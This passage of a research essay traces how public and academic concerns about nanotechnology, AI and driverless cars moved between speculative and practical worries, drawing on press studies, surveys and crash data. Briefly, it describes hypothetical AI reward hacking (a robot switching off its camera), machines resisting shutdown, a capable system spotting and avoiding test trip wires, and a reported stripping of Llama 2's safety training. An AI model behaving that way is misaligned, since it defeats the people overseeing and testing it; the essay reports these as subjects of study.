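In a 2007 book on nanoethics, the editors gave the simplest defence of speculation, which was that raising a concern that proved irrelevant would do less harm than being unprepared for a real one. Nordmann and Rip answered that this ignores what else ethicists could have done with the time. A stronger defence is that a small chance of an enormous harm can matter as much as a certain but smaller one. For example, a one-in-a-thousand chance of a million deaths has the same expected toll as a thousand certain deaths. But the result of this calculation depends largely on the probability chosen, and nobody had a credible one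 for assemblers.

The philosopher Armin Grunwald took a position between the two sides. He accepted speculation about future technology as long as people were clear about how little they knew. He considered it a kind of exploratory philosophy and thought no one should mistake it for applied ethics, which helps people decide what to do.

Nordmann's rule works well for grey goo, because the machines never arrived. But it depends on telling which futures are incredible, and experts are often bad at this. Anyone applying it in 1934 would have told Szilard to forget about nuclear chain reactions, because the year before Rutherford had dismissed the idea of getting power from atoms as moonshine. Even Nordmann's example of brain signals looks less far-fetched now. In 2023 two American teams used implants to turn paralysed patients' attempts to speak into text at more than 60 words a minute, a little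 under half the speed of ordinary conversation. The workshop's date was too early, but Nordmann was right that the patients were not transmitting thoughts, since the implants picked up the brain's signals for moving the mouth and throat.

According to *The Historical Development of Ethics of Emerging Technologies* (2025), ethicists mostly reacted to mature technologies before the late 2000s, then turned to emerging ones and became more concerned with policy. If concerns about nanotechnology became more practical, it was partly because ethicists tried to give useful advice before the technology was in use.

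### One name for two technologies

Drexler used "nanotechnology" to mean building things with assemblers. In 2005, British Standards published a much broader definition, which covered any design, production or use of structures by controlling their shape and size at 100 nanometres or less (a human hair is roughly 80,000 nanometres wide). By this definition, a sunscreen with fine enough zinc oxide particles is nanotechnology.

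Researchers had a financial reason to prefer the broad definition. Governments worldwide spent more than $65.7 billion on nanotechnology between 2000 and 2011, according to Lorenzet. Some critics thought the word was just a new label for ordinary chemistry, physics and engineering, and Physics World conceded that scientists of all kinds had happily used it in their grant proposals. Very little of the money went to assemblers. Richard Smalley, a Nobel Prize-winning chemist who had campaigned for the American programme, argued that assemblers could not work because the "fingers" that moved the atoms would be too fat and too sticky.

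Some scientists still held the older ambition. Physics World's *The future of nanotechnology* (2004) called grey goo unlikely but said a "radical nanotechnology" could still bring great benefits. In 2006 the researchers Ortwin Renn and Mihail Roco expected nanotechnology to advance in stages from simple nanomaterials to devices that engineers would begin designing molecule by molecule between 2015 and 2020. Chemists have since built molecules with moving parts, but nobody has built anything like Drexler's assembler.

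The concerns therefore changed mainly because "nanotechnology" came to mean nanomaterials rather than assemblers. Assemblers were as far away as ever, so growing nearness cannot explain why people talked about them less. Nanomaterials were in more than 1,000 American consumer products by about 2010, and the questions about them were practical from the start. Because both were called "nanotechnology", someone who read only the headlines would have thought that a single technology had matured and its critics had become more sensible.

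Researchers could have separated the two by asking the same people over several years about self-replicating machines and about fine particles in consumer goods. But as Dudo and colleagues note, most opinion research covered nanotechnology in general. One American survey found that scientists in the field were more worried than the public about some long-term effects on health and the environment. Those scientists knew which materials were in use, while many members of the public may have had no particular technology in mind.

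In October 2011 the European Commission recommended a definition of "nanomaterial" for use in law. It required at least half of a material's particles, by number, to measure between 1 and 100 nanometres in at least one dimension. Diesel soot can meet this definition, which does not depend on whether a material can copy itself.

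## Artificial intelligence before ChatGPT, 1950 to 2022

Fears about thinking machines are older than the name "artificial intelligence", which dates from a 1955 proposal for a summer workshop. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) predicted that in about fifty years a computer would imitate a person well enough that an average judge would have at most a 70% chance of telling the two apart after five minutes of questions. He then answered nine objections, most of which deny that a machine could think, for example because it has no soul or could never enjoy strawberries and cream.

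Only one of the nine objections is about what would happen if machines could think. Turing called it the "Heads in the Sand" objection, which says that the consequences would be too dreadful, so we should hope machines can't think. He thought most people who considered the matter felt this to some degree and needed consolation more than a refutation. In a talk the next year, he said people should expect machines to take control at some stage.

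Norbert Wiener (1960), a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, pointed out in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* that machines work so fast that people may not understand what one is doing until it has finished. A machine that learns may also find strategies that its programmer never considered. After 10 to 20 hours of training, checkers programs could already beat the people who wrote them.

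Wiener then imagined a learning machine that decides when to fire nuclear missiles. It could not learn from real nuclear wars, so it would have to practise on war games. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country wanted, the machine might win by those rules and still destroy the country. He also gave a more ordinary example, a bottle factory programmed for maximum output. It could make so many unsaleable bottles that it bankrupted its owner before he learned he should have stopped it.

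In 1965 I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, described an "intelligence explosion". He argued that because designing machines is intellectual work, a machine better than people at all such work could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good thought the first such machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. He thought someone would probably build it before 2000. Turing and Good therefore raised speculative concerns about a technology they expected within a lifetime.

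### Automation and data banks

Practical concerns are as old as speculative ones. In *The Human Use of Human Beings*, first published in 1950, Wiener predicted that demand for factory workers who do purely repetitive tasks would end abruptly and permanently. By the early 1960s, automatic machinery was rolling steel, mining coal and sorting oranges and bank cheques. In 1964 the United States set up a national commission on automation, which reported two years later that technology eliminated particular jobs but not work in general.

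Another dispute began when government advisers proposed a national data centre to combine the statistical records of federal agencies. At congressional hearings in 1966, opponents warned that it could end up holding a computer file on every citizen. The government never built the centre, and in 1974 Congress passed the Privacy Act, which restricted what federal agencies could do with personal records.

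In the practical debates of the 1960s, people mostly talked about "automation" and "computers", while Good wrote about "ultraintelligent machines". A researcher who searches old newspapers for "artificial intelligence" will miss most of those practical debates and may conclude that practical concerns arrived later than they did.

### Thirty years of the New York Times

The longest study of AI in the press, Fast and Horvitz's *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), has little data for its early years. In short summaries of *New York Times* articles from 1956 to 1986, it found only 40 that mentioned AI, the earliest from 1977. The first worry it found about AI taking jobs appeared in the early 1980s, well after the commission on automation had reported.

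Fast and Horvitz's main analysis covers more than three million full articles from 1986 to 2016. They selected the more than 8,000 paragraphs that contained "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot", and paid three online workers to read each one. The workers rated how relevant the paragraph was to AI and how optimistic it was, and ticked the hopes and concerns it expressed from a list. An article counted as expressing a concern if at least one worker ticked that concern for any of its paragraphs. The graphs show the share of each year's AI articles that expressed each concern.

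The share of AI articles that mentioned people losing control of AI was more than three times as high in recent years as in the 1980s. Fears about jobs rose sharply, and hopes that AI would make work easier became less common. Concern about the ethics of AI also rose, but this category covered machines that lack ethical reasoning, not companies that use them unfairly. A 2015 article in this category, for example, reported Elon Musk's and Stephen Hawking's fears about machines without morality. Much of this "ethical" concern was therefore speculative.

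Coverage of AI also grew rapidly from late 2009, so total attention to these concerns must have risen faster than their share of coverage. Practical concerns grew alongside speculative ones rather than replacing them. Optimistic articles still outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one throughout.

The figures for loss of control are based on only 231 mentions in thirty years, or about eight a year. Some of the labels are also wrong. When Fast and Horvitz checked the paragraphs that at least one worker had labelled as about military uses, about a fifth were not. Requiring two workers to apply the label would have removed these errors but missed 41% of the real cases. Fast and Horvitz also defined loss of control partly by referring to the films *The Terminator* and *Ex Machina*, so some mentions may come from film reviews.

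To check whether the trend extended beyond one newspaper, the researchers trained a program to recognise the fear of losing control and ran it on five years of Reddit posts. The share of posts about AI that expressed this fear also rose.

### Did the fears follow progress?

Fast and Horvitz did not compare the concerns with any measure of what AI could do, so the only evidence here is their timing. Complaints that AI was progressing too slowly peaked in 1988, at the start of an "AI winter" in which companies cut back after the technology fell short of its promises. Coverage reached its lowest point in 1995. The fear of losing control became common only after AI had recovered. One would expect the opposite if people worried about losing control mainly while AI seemed far away.

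Events also affected the timing. Coverage started to climb about three years before 2012, when image-recognition results persuaded most researchers of the power of neural networks, programs that learn from examples through layers of simple connected units. Fast and Horvitz mention the revival of neural networks as a possible cause, but they also mention a 2009 front-page story about computer scientists who had met at Asilomar to debate whether to limit some AI research. Horvitz co-chaired that group, so some of the rise he later measured may have come from experts, including him, speaking publicly about the danger.

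The technology people had in mind also changed. In the 1950s the newspaper used "robot" mostly for guided missiles, and in the next two decades mostly for spacecraft. The subjects most closely associated with AI included space weapons in the late 1980s, chess in the late 1990s, search engines in the late 2000s and driverless vehicles after 2010. People who feared losing control of "AI" in 1986 and in 2016 may therefore have had quite different machines in mind.

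### From superintelligence to a broken vase

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom argued that a machine far more capable than people could have almost any goal, and that almost any goal would give it reason to gather resources and stop people switching it off, a pattern known as instrumental convergence. He warned that if its makers got the goal wrong, they might be unable to correct it. That autumn, Elon Musk called AI humanity's biggest existential threat.

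In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with large-scale risks, published an open letter that thousands of people eventually signed, including Hawking, Musk and many AI researchers. The mildly worded letter said that AI systems must do what we want them to do. Its accompanying list of research topics included unemployment, legal liability for driverless cars and privacy, alongside the control of much more advanced machines.

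The next year, researchers at Google, OpenAI and two universities turned part of Bostrom's concern into a programme of experiments. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) covered accidents, meaning unintended harm from badly designed systems. The researchers thought that discussing superintelligent machines was unnecessary for this purpose and could make the debate too speculative. Instead, they described five problems using the example of an imaginary office-cleaning robot.

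| Problem | What the cleaning robot might do |
|---|---|
| Side effects | Knock over a vase because that is the quickest way through the room |
| Reward hacking | Switch off its camera so that it sees no mess |
| Oversight that costs too much to repeat often | Throw away a mobile phone because nobody has time to check every decision |
| Unsafe exploration | Try putting a wet mop in an electrical socket |
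| New surroundings | Use methods that are safe in an office but dangerous in a factory |

The vase example shows how the conversion worked. Suppose that a robot earns 10 points for moving a box across a room and loses 1 point if it takes the longer route around a vase. There is no penalty for breaking the vase, so the robot scores 10 by going straight through it and 9 by going around. The robot would break the vase without malice, because its designer forgot to penalize the damage. Wiener's bottle factory has the same fault, and so does Bostrom's machine that ruins the world while pursuing a carelessly chosen goal.

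A designer could deduct 5 points for a broken vase, which would make the careful route better. But a room also contains sockets, walls and countless other things that a robot could damage, and nobody can list them all. Amodei and colleagues therefore considered a general penalty for changing the room:

score = task reward − λ × d(*s*ᵢ, *s*₀)

Here *s*₀ is the state of the room at the start, *s*ᵢ is its state now, d measures the difference between them, and λ sets how much the difference matters. But the robot would lose points whenever anything changed, so it would have a reason to stop people from moving the furniture.

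A better version compares the room with how it would have been if the robot had done nothing. But doing nothing can also cause harm, since a robot that suddenly stops while carrying a heavy box may drop it. The designer also has to decide what counts as a difference. A spinning fan is always changing if the robot tracks the blades' position, but not if it only records that the fan is on.

Another idea is to penalise the robot for having too much influence over its surroundings. One standard measure of influence counts how many distinct outcomes an agent can reliably choose between. A button that cuts the power to a million homes scores very low on that measure, because it offers only two choices. The penalty might even lead the robot to smash the vase, because doing so removes the option of breaking it later.

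Amodei and colleagues proposed testing such ideas in a simple simulated world where the goal stayed the same but the obstacles moved each time, to see whether a program could learn to leave the obstacles alone without being told to. Researchers at the AI company DeepMind published similar tests in 2017. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) describes one in which a program has to reach a destination without changing its surroundings in a way it can't reverse. The shortest route pushes a box into a corner, where it stays for good, and standard learning programs took that route. Later work, such as *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020), tried to give programs an incentive to keep other tasks possible.

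Within about three years, a worry from a philosophy book had therefore become a test that a program could pass or fail. It helped that the technology was nearer, because researchers now had programs that could learn to play video games and were already exploiting glitches to win. When Good wrote in 1965, there was nothing comparable to experiment on.

The test left out much of the original worry, however. A program that pushes a box into a corner takes no account of the box, but it is not trying to outwit anyone. Amodei and colleagues recognised this difficulty. They suggested leaving deliberate weaknesses in a system as trip wires to reveal whether it would cheat, but warned that a sufficiently capable system might notice and avoid them. Success in the simulated room would show that a designer had dealt with carelessness in a simple program, but it would be little evidence of how a machine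 would behave if it understood it was being tested.

### Ethics in the newspapers

While some researchers were making speculative concerns testable, news outlets were giving more space to concerns about systems already in use. Nguyen and Hekman (2022), in *The news framing of artificial intelligence*, studied 3,098 articles from *The New York Times*, *The Guardian*, *Wired* and *Gizmodo*, published between January 2010 and May 2021. They used a program to sort the articles into 14 groups by vocabulary, then checked a sample by hand and agreed with its grouping about 90% of the time. The number of articles about governing AI rose from 2 in 2012 to 84 in 2019. Coverage moved from research and science fiction towards the effects of AI on business, politics and society.

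Nguyen and Hekman's study is the best evidence from the period for the usual claim that concerns shift from speculative to practical, but it did not count mentions of extinction or lost control. The researchers searched articles for words connected with four risks: biased data, surveillance, cybercrime or cyberwar, and false information. All four were largely practical concerns by then. More than half of the articles mentioned at least one, and such mentions became more common over time. The results can therefore show that practical concerns grew, but not that speculative ones shrank.

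Other studies put the rise in ethics coverage late in the decade. Chuan, Tsai and Cho examined five American newspapers from 2009 to 2018 and found that AI coverage was mainly about business and technology, according to *Landscape of Generative AI in Global News* (2024). *An Alien in the Newsroom* (2024) reports that they also found a dramatic increase in ethics coverage from 2017 to 2018. In 2018 the public learned that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had harvested data from millions of Facebook users, and researchers showed that commercial face-analysis programs made far more mistakes with darker-skinned women than with lighter-skinned men. Google employees also protested against a contract to analyse military drone footage. These events all involved technology in use and are a likelier cause of the increase than any change in forecasts about AI.

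Ethics was still a niche topic in AI coverage, according to *Ever heard of ethical AI?* (2022), which reviewed press studies from several countries. By 2020 much of this coverage concerned rules and institutions. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) found that guidelines and frameworks were the most common subject of that year's articles on AI ethics, at 21%, followed by facial recognition at 20%. The biggest story was a European Commission policy paper, followed by Google's dismissal of Timnit Gebru, one of the researchers who had tested the face-analysis programs.

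If a few reporters or experts changed the subject, press coverage as a whole could appear to shift. Nguyen and Hekman found 1,098 writers in their sample, but one reporter, Cade Metz, wrote close to 200 of the articles. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) cites research on thirty years of American and British coverage in which the ten most cited AI scholars took up 70% of the space given to such experts.

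### The near-term and long-term camps

By this time, many researchers placed themselves in one of two camps. In 2016 Kate Crawford, who studies the social effects of AI, complained that fears of superintelligence distracted people from real problems such as biased software, an argument that became much more prominent in 2023. Some in the other camp replied that the dangers of advanced AI were far greater than existing problems.

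Seth Baum, who studies catastrophic risks, called the camps "presentists" and "futurists" in 2018. He thought the more important division was between researchers who wanted AI to benefit society and those who pursued it mainly out of intellectual interest. Presentists and futurists could work together to persuade the intellectually motivated researchers to care about the effects of their work. Baum also thought it was often better to emphasise near-term AI to officials and other researchers, because they were more interested in it. If futurists follow this advice, their public statements will become more practical even if their private concerns do not change.

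Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, both then at Cambridge University, argued in 2019 that separating the camps was a mistake because their problems were connected. The rules and institutions governments create for today's AI, for example, may determine how well they can deal with more powerful systems later.

Prunkl and Whittlestone objected to the labels "near-term" and "long-term". One guide to careers in AI policy defined near-term issues as those society was already facing, and long-term issues as those that depended on much more advanced AI. Because the first definition is about time and the second is about technology, some issues fit neither. Prunkl and Whittlestone preferred to separate the four things the labels conflate and treat each as a matter of degree. They described their own research as concerning the longer-term effects of fairly simple AI, such as a gradual change in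 what people expect to keep private. They thought the division into two camps had led researchers to neglect such questions.

Researchers also choose different problems partly because harms differ in certainty and size. Those who want to work on well-understood problems tend to choose present systems, while those who want to prevent the worst outcomes may accept more speculation. Moral views also influence the choice, so someone who thinks the worst-off should come first may work on unfair algorithms whatever they believe about superintelligence.

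Beliefs about progress also affect these choices. Prunkl and Whittlestone point out that preparing for advanced AI seems more urgent to someone who expects rapid advances within a few years, whereas someone who expects slow progress can deal with today's problems first. By this reasoning, as with Ng's comparison to overpopulation on Mars, speculative concern would increase as the technology seemed nearer.

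### The year before ChatGPT

A study of American newspapers just before ChatGPT found few speculative concerns about AI. Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026), in *Disappointment or hype?*, examined 208 articles about AI that *The New York Times*, *The Washington Post* and *The Wall Street Journal* published between July 2021 and June 2022. Of these, 90% focused mainly on the present. Only a few mentioned a threat to humanity's existence, and the terms "superintelligence" and "artificial general intelligence" rarely appeared except when writers criticised them as hype.

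The most common complaint, in 53% of the articles, was that AI did not work well enough. About a quarter raised bias or inequality, a similar number raised power and regulation, and a fifth raised surveillance or privacy. Mass unemployment, often considered a practical concern, appeared in only five articles. Several articles said that AI had fallen short of its promises, and some welcomed this because it protected jobs. Practical concerns seemed to have replaced grand fears, as the usual claim predicts, but journalists were writing about the present partly because the more ambitious kinds of AI seemed further away than they had a few years before.

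Only five articles focused solely on the future, but 41% of the sample compared the present with the future, and the great majority of those expected AI to improve in at least some respects. Four of the five future-only articles emphasised benefits, while articles that focused only on the present were more likely to emphasise costs. Vicsek and colleagues took almost half of their sample from *The Wall Street Journal*, a business newspaper with the most positive coverage of the three, which may have made the results more practical and more optimistic. They also coded articles differently from Fast and Horvitz, so we can't tell from the two studies how far the fear of losing control had fallen since 2016. The sample ends on 30 June 2022, five months before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

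## Driverless cars, 2012 to 2026

Driverless cars are a useful test because they seemed near, then further off, then near again. If concerns become practical as a technology seems nearer, people should have asked practical questions at first, speculative ones when the expected date slipped, and practical ones again when cars with nobody at the wheel began carrying passengers.

### A moving arrival date

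In September 2012 Sergey Brin, a co-founder of Google, said ordinary people would be able to use self-driving cars within five years. In August 2016 Ford promised a car with no steering wheel or pedals for taxi fleets by 2021, and General Motors (GM) later planned to launch driverless taxis in 2019. But in 2019 Ford's chief executive admitted the industry had overestimated how soon the cars would arrive, and GM's subsidiary Cruise postponed its taxi launch. Argo AI, which Ford and Volkswagen had funded, closed in October 2022.

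Waymo, formerly Google's self-driving car project, had already begun a small commercial service. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) dates Waymo's first public service to 2020, in Phoenix. Waymo added San Francisco in 2022 and Los Angeles in 2023. By the end of 2025 its cars had driven 170.7 million miles without a human driver, according to company figures in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026).

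The public did not necessarily change its mind when the companies did. In a 2019 survey reported by Insurance Journal (2019), 55% of Americans still believed that most cars would be able to drive themselves by 2029.

### Whom should the car hit?

In the confident years, the best-known ethical question about driverless cars was whom a car should hit if it had to hit someone. Philosophers call this the trolley problem, after a case Philippa Foot published in 1967, in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it towards one. The question was speculative for cars because it required a car to recognise everyone in its path, know who would die in each case and choose between them, which no car could do.

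*The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2015; published in *Science* in 2016) reports six online surveys with a total of 1,928 American participants. In the first, 76% thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. In the second, only 23% approved of sacrificing the passenger to save one pedestrian.

Participants admired cars that minimise casualties but did not want to own one. In the sixth survey, their median rating of how likely they were to consider buying a driverless car was 59 without government regulation, but 21 if the government required cars to minimise casualties even at the passenger's expense. Bonnefon and colleagues concluded that such a rule might increase total deaths, for example if it saved ten people a year in these dilemmas but slower sales led to eleven more deaths in ordinary crashes.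 The participants earned 25 cents each and were not a representative sample of Americans.

The same three researchers then helped build the Moral Machine, a website that showed visitors crashes with two possible outcomes and asked which they preferred. Each session had 13 crashes, which varied in nine factors, such as the victims' ages and whether they were crossing legally. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) analysed 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. The strongest preferences were for sparing people over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Averaged over the other factors, visitors were 49 percentage points more likely to spare young characters than old ones. Visitors chose to take part, so the results describe their own preferences rather than those of whole countries.

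Both teams justified their work by saying that driverless cars were near. Awad and colleagues wrote that the cars would soon be on the roads, so people had to agree beforehand on how the cars should behave. These researchers took up a speculative question because they expected the cars soon, the opposite of what the usual claim predicts. Their reasoning also fits poorly with construal level theory, which links abstract questions to distant events.

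### The objection from braking distances

Critics replied that real cars do not face a choice of victims. *Ethical issues in focus by the autonomous vehicles industry* (Martinho, Herber and colleagues, 2021) summarises the main objections: such choices would be extremely rare, nobody in traffic knows for certain who will die, and the scenarios assume that a car has enough control to select a victim but not enough to avoid the crash.

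Suppose a child steps out from behind a van 10 metres ahead of a car. Braking hard on a dry road, the car slows by 7 metres per second every second, so it needs about 6 metres to stop from 20 miles per hour and 13 metres from 30. Ignoring reaction time, it stops before reaching the child at the lower speed, but at the higher speed it hits the child at about 14 miles per hour. The important decision is how fast to drive past parked vans, and engineers can make it without ranking lives. An Intel document that Martinho and colleagues quote takes this approach, requiring a car to slow down wherever a hidden child might emerge.

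The survey format also affects the answers. *Trolleys, crashes, and perception* (Tolmeijer, Arpatzoglou and colleagues, 2023) found that people's preferences changed when the survey added time pressure and an option beyond the usual two.

Some philosophers still think trolley cases are useful. In *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, Keeling (2019) rejects four arguments for ignoring them, including the argument that they will never happen. Milder versions are plausible. If a bus swerves into a car's lane on a narrow bridge, the car has to brake and hit the bus or steer into the side of the bridge, and each option puts different people at risk. Even in ordinary driving, a car that gives a cyclist more room may leave less for oncoming traffic.

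In 2017 a German government commission proposed that driverless cars should put human life before animal life and never choose between people by personal features such as age. The proposed rule on age conflicts with the preference of Moral Machine visitors for saving the young. Germany's 2021 law on driverless vehicles included a similar ban on choosing by personal features. Part of a speculative question, the trolley problem, thus became a matter of law, although writing such a rule is much easier than devising a test of whether a car obeys it.

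### Tempe and San Francisco

On 18 March 2018 an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American transport accidents, found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her first as a vehicle, then as an unknown object and then as a bicycle, and failed to predict that she would cross the car's path. The crash therefore did not involve a choice between one life and another. Uber had switched off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while the computer was driving, and the safety operator was looking at her phone.

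The death raised the question of who was responsible. Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks. Prosecutors decided the company was not criminally liable but charged the operator, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Bonnefon and colleagues had also raised liability, but they asked whether a buyer who chose a car's moral settings would share the blame. In Tempe, the practical question was how to divide responsibility between a distracted employee and the company that relied on her.

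Reporting rules also became stricter. California had required companies testing driverless cars to report crashes since 2014, and in 2021 the federal road safety regulator introduced a national requirement. The national rule initially covered any physical contact, so companies had to report scrapes that a human driver would have ignored. In June 2025 the regulator raised the threshold, bringing it closer to the one for reporting ordinary crashes to the police.

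The reports became an issue after a crash in San Francisco on 2 October 2023. A human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise taxi, which hit her, stopped, and then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. Pulling over after a crash is normally a sensible precaution, but here it caused the worst part of the accident because it did not allow for someone being under the car. Three weeks later, California suspended Cruise's driverless permits and accused the company of withholding information about the dragging. In 2024 Cruise paid a federal penalty for incomplete crash reports and admitted submitting a false one, and in December GM stopped funding Cruise's taxis.

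### Who has counted the crashes

Most early comparisons with human drivers involved Waymo, the only large operator to publish its driverless mileage. In one, researchers from Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re examined liability claims from 25.3 million miles of driving and reported 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than for human drivers. In 2025 Waymo's own researchers published a comparison covering 56.7 million miles and found that the largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections.

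In July 2026, Teoh and colleagues at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which car insurers fund, published their analysis as a preprint. To decide which of the companies' many minor incidents were comparable with crashes in police records, they read the description of each incident and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. Of 736 incidents between 2021 and 2024, they answered yes or maybe for 159. Of these, 64 involved Waymo cars without a driver, over about 50 million miles.

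Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers in the same places, a rate 68% lower. Its rate was 76% lower in Phoenix and 35% lower in San Francisco, but slightly higher than the human rate in Austin, where it had driven little. Teoh and colleagues acknowledge that their judgements about reporting were subjective and that the results may not apply to other companies.

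Waymo's cars had 81% fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers, but nearly half of its cars in the 64 crashes were empty, so there were fewer people to hurt. No one died in Waymo's crashes, but at the human rate its cars would have been in only about one fatal crash over 50 million miles. That distance is too short to show whether driverless cars kill fewer people.

Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, worked around the missing mileage data by comparing types of crash across all companies. Driverless cars had a smaller proportion of single-vehicle crashes and of crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path. They were also much less likely to be the vehicle that ran into the back of another. This method cannot show whether driverless cars crash less often. Jang also relied on a language model to classify the companies' own descriptions of the crashes.

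These studies show whether driverless cars are safer than human drivers, a question people were asking before driverless taxis existed. In 2015 Bonnefon and colleagues could only cite a prediction that the technology might eliminate up to 90% of accidents. Researchers can now test that prediction, but none of these studies measures whom a car puts at risk when it cannot avoid a crash.

### Fear of riding in one

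The AAA, an American motoring organisation, regularly asks drivers whether they would be afraid to ride in a self-driving vehicle.

| Survey | Afraid |
|---|---|
| Early 2016 | 75% |
| Early 2017 | 78% |
| Late 2017 | 63% |
| Spring 2018, after Tempe | 73% |
| 2019 | 71% |
| 2022 | 55% |
| 2023 | 68% |
| 2024 | 66% |
| 2025 | 61% |

*Self-driving car crashes put a dent in consumer trust, poll says* (Hawkins) reports that fear rose ten points after the Tempe crash, although another crash in the news that spring involved a Tesla whose driver was supposed to be supervising it. *Who's Afraid of Self-Driving Cars?* reports that fear was still high in 2019. Later figures from Carlist's *Self-Driving Technology Concerns On The Rise* and FI Magazine's *Drivers Fear Driverless Tech* (2025) show a low point in 2022, when the industry was scaling back, and a sharp rise the next year. If anything, people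 were more afraid when the cars seemed closer. But a few surveys, with crashes in between, are weak evidence that this was the reason for their fear.

The share of drivers who feared self-driving vehicles fell by ten percentage points between surveys in 2017 and 2023, but so did the share who would trust one. In 2017, 19% would trust one and 4% were unsure, according to Automotive Fleet's *Americans Remain Wary of Self-Driving Cars* (2017). In 2023, 9% would trust one and about a quarter were unsure.

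Some drivers may also have had the wrong technology in mind. In Automotive Fleet's *Survey Reveals Increasing Fear of Self-Driving Cars*, 22% of Americans expected systems with names like Autopilot to drive a car without supervision. The AAA also does not ask what people are afraid of, so someone worried about a car sacrificing them gives the same answer as someone worried about faulty brakes.

### Did the trolley problem go away and come back?

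Nobody appears to have counted year by year how often people discussed the trolley problem and how often they discussed safety, so the idea that safety replaced the trolley problem is only an impression. The closest thing to such a count, by Martinho and colleagues, does not track change over time. They found references to the trolley problem in more than half of 238 academic publications on the ethics of driverless cars. None of the 86 reports they read from 29 companies with permits to test in California discussed a dilemma of this kind, though many discussed rare and dangerous situations.

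The academic figure exaggerates the trolley problem's place in the wider debate, because the researchers searched for publications that mentioned ethics or morals, which would have excluded an engineer's paper on braking. The company reports have the opposite bias, since companies write them for investors, customers and regulators and have little reason to discuss cars killing their passengers. The shift from speculative to practical concerns between philosophers' papers from 2016 and insurers' studies from 2026 may be entirely due to the difference in who wrote them.

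If speculation returns when a technology seems further away, interest in the trolley problem should have grown between about 2019 and 2022. Interest did continue. In 2021 *Enabling Technologies for Urban Smart Mobility* described full automation as still far from reality, but named behaviour in trolley-like situations as the main ethical concern. Without yearly counts, however, we cannot tell whether such work was becoming more common, and papers from those years may reflect interests that began when the cars seemed close. Some academics had not noticed that driverless cars now seemed further away. *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies*, also from 2021, said that several major manufacturers planned to release fully driverless cars by 2024.

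Discussion of trolley-like cases continued even after commercial service began. In *All things equal*, Milford, Malgir and colleagues (2025) put two such cases to 46 people who design, deploy or regulate driverless vehicles. By the time they published the interviews, Waymo had been selling driverless rides for more than four years.

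## What was written about AI after ChatGPT, 2022 to 2024

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and within weeks millions of people had talked to an advanced AI system. The release offers a test of the usual claim. If the claim is right, texts written after that date should be more practical than earlier ones.

ChatGPT's release made worries about chatbots practical, but it also led some people to conclude that AGI would come sooner than they had thought, which gave them more reason to write about it. Studies of this period mostly count texts without asking the writers when they expect AGI, so they can show how writing changed after the release, but not how it changed as writers' forecasts changed.

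Zai, Rohrbach and Hänggli Fricker (2025), in *Voices and media frames in the public debate on artificial intelligence*, examined Swiss, German, British and American newspapers over the two years ending 13 days before ChatGPT's release. Most coverage presented AI as progress or discussed its effects on the economy, usually favourably, and ethics got little space. Practical concerns could therefore grow by replacing favourable coverage, without taking any space from speculative concerns.

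### Sorting the posts on LessWrong

The most detailed before-and-after comparison covers LessWrong, a forum founded by the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. Its members had spent more than a decade discussing how advanced AI might destroy humanity. In a 2023 survey of members, the median age was 29 and more than half worked in computing. Although they don't represent the general public, they are a demanding test of the claim because few groups were more attached to speculative concerns.

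The researchers collected 884 posts about AI risk or alignment (the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) from the year before ChatGPT and the year after. A program grouped the posts and their comments by meaning into 108 topics. The researchers chose two topics, read ten posts and ten comments from them, and studied six posts closely.

They identified two kinds of risk from this reading. "Abstract" risk comes from the AI itself, as when a superintelligent machine with a carelessly chosen goal turns the planet into paperclips, and the arguments about it are philosophical. "Tangible" risk comes mainly from people misusing existing systems, for example to write malware or build a bomb, and people use demonstrations to argue about it. In one post about tangible risk, the writers reported that they had undone the safety training of Llama 2, a language model from Meta, for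 less than $200.

The researchers then wrote 32 model sentences for each kind of risk and used a program to score every post in four steps:

1. The program turned each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so that texts on similar subjects have similar lists. It could read only a few hundred words at a time, so the researchers cut long posts into chunks and averaged the results.
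2. It measured how similar the post was to each of the 64 model sentences.
3. For each kind of risk, it combined the post's best match with its average match: score = 0.7 × best match + 0.3 × average of all 32.
4. It labelled the post with whichever kind had the higher score. The tangible score minus the abstract score gave the post's "tangible lean".

Suppose a post's best tangible match is 0.50 and its average tangible match is 0.20. Its tangible score is 0.35 + 0.06 = 0.41. If its best abstract match is 0.40 and its average is 0.30, its abstract score is 0.28 + 0.09 = 0.37. The program labels the post tangible, with a lean of 0.04, so one very similar sentence can decide the label even when the post is closer on average to the abstract sentences.

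To check the program's labels, three people each sorted the same 40 posts, then settled their disagreements by discussion. The program matched their final answers on 34 of the 40 posts (85%). Before the discussion, any two of the people had agreed on about 80% of the posts, so the program did about as well as a person. With only 40 posts, though, its true accuracy could plausibly be from about 71% to 93%. Many posts were hard to sort because they discussed both kinds of risk.

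### A smaller share of a larger total

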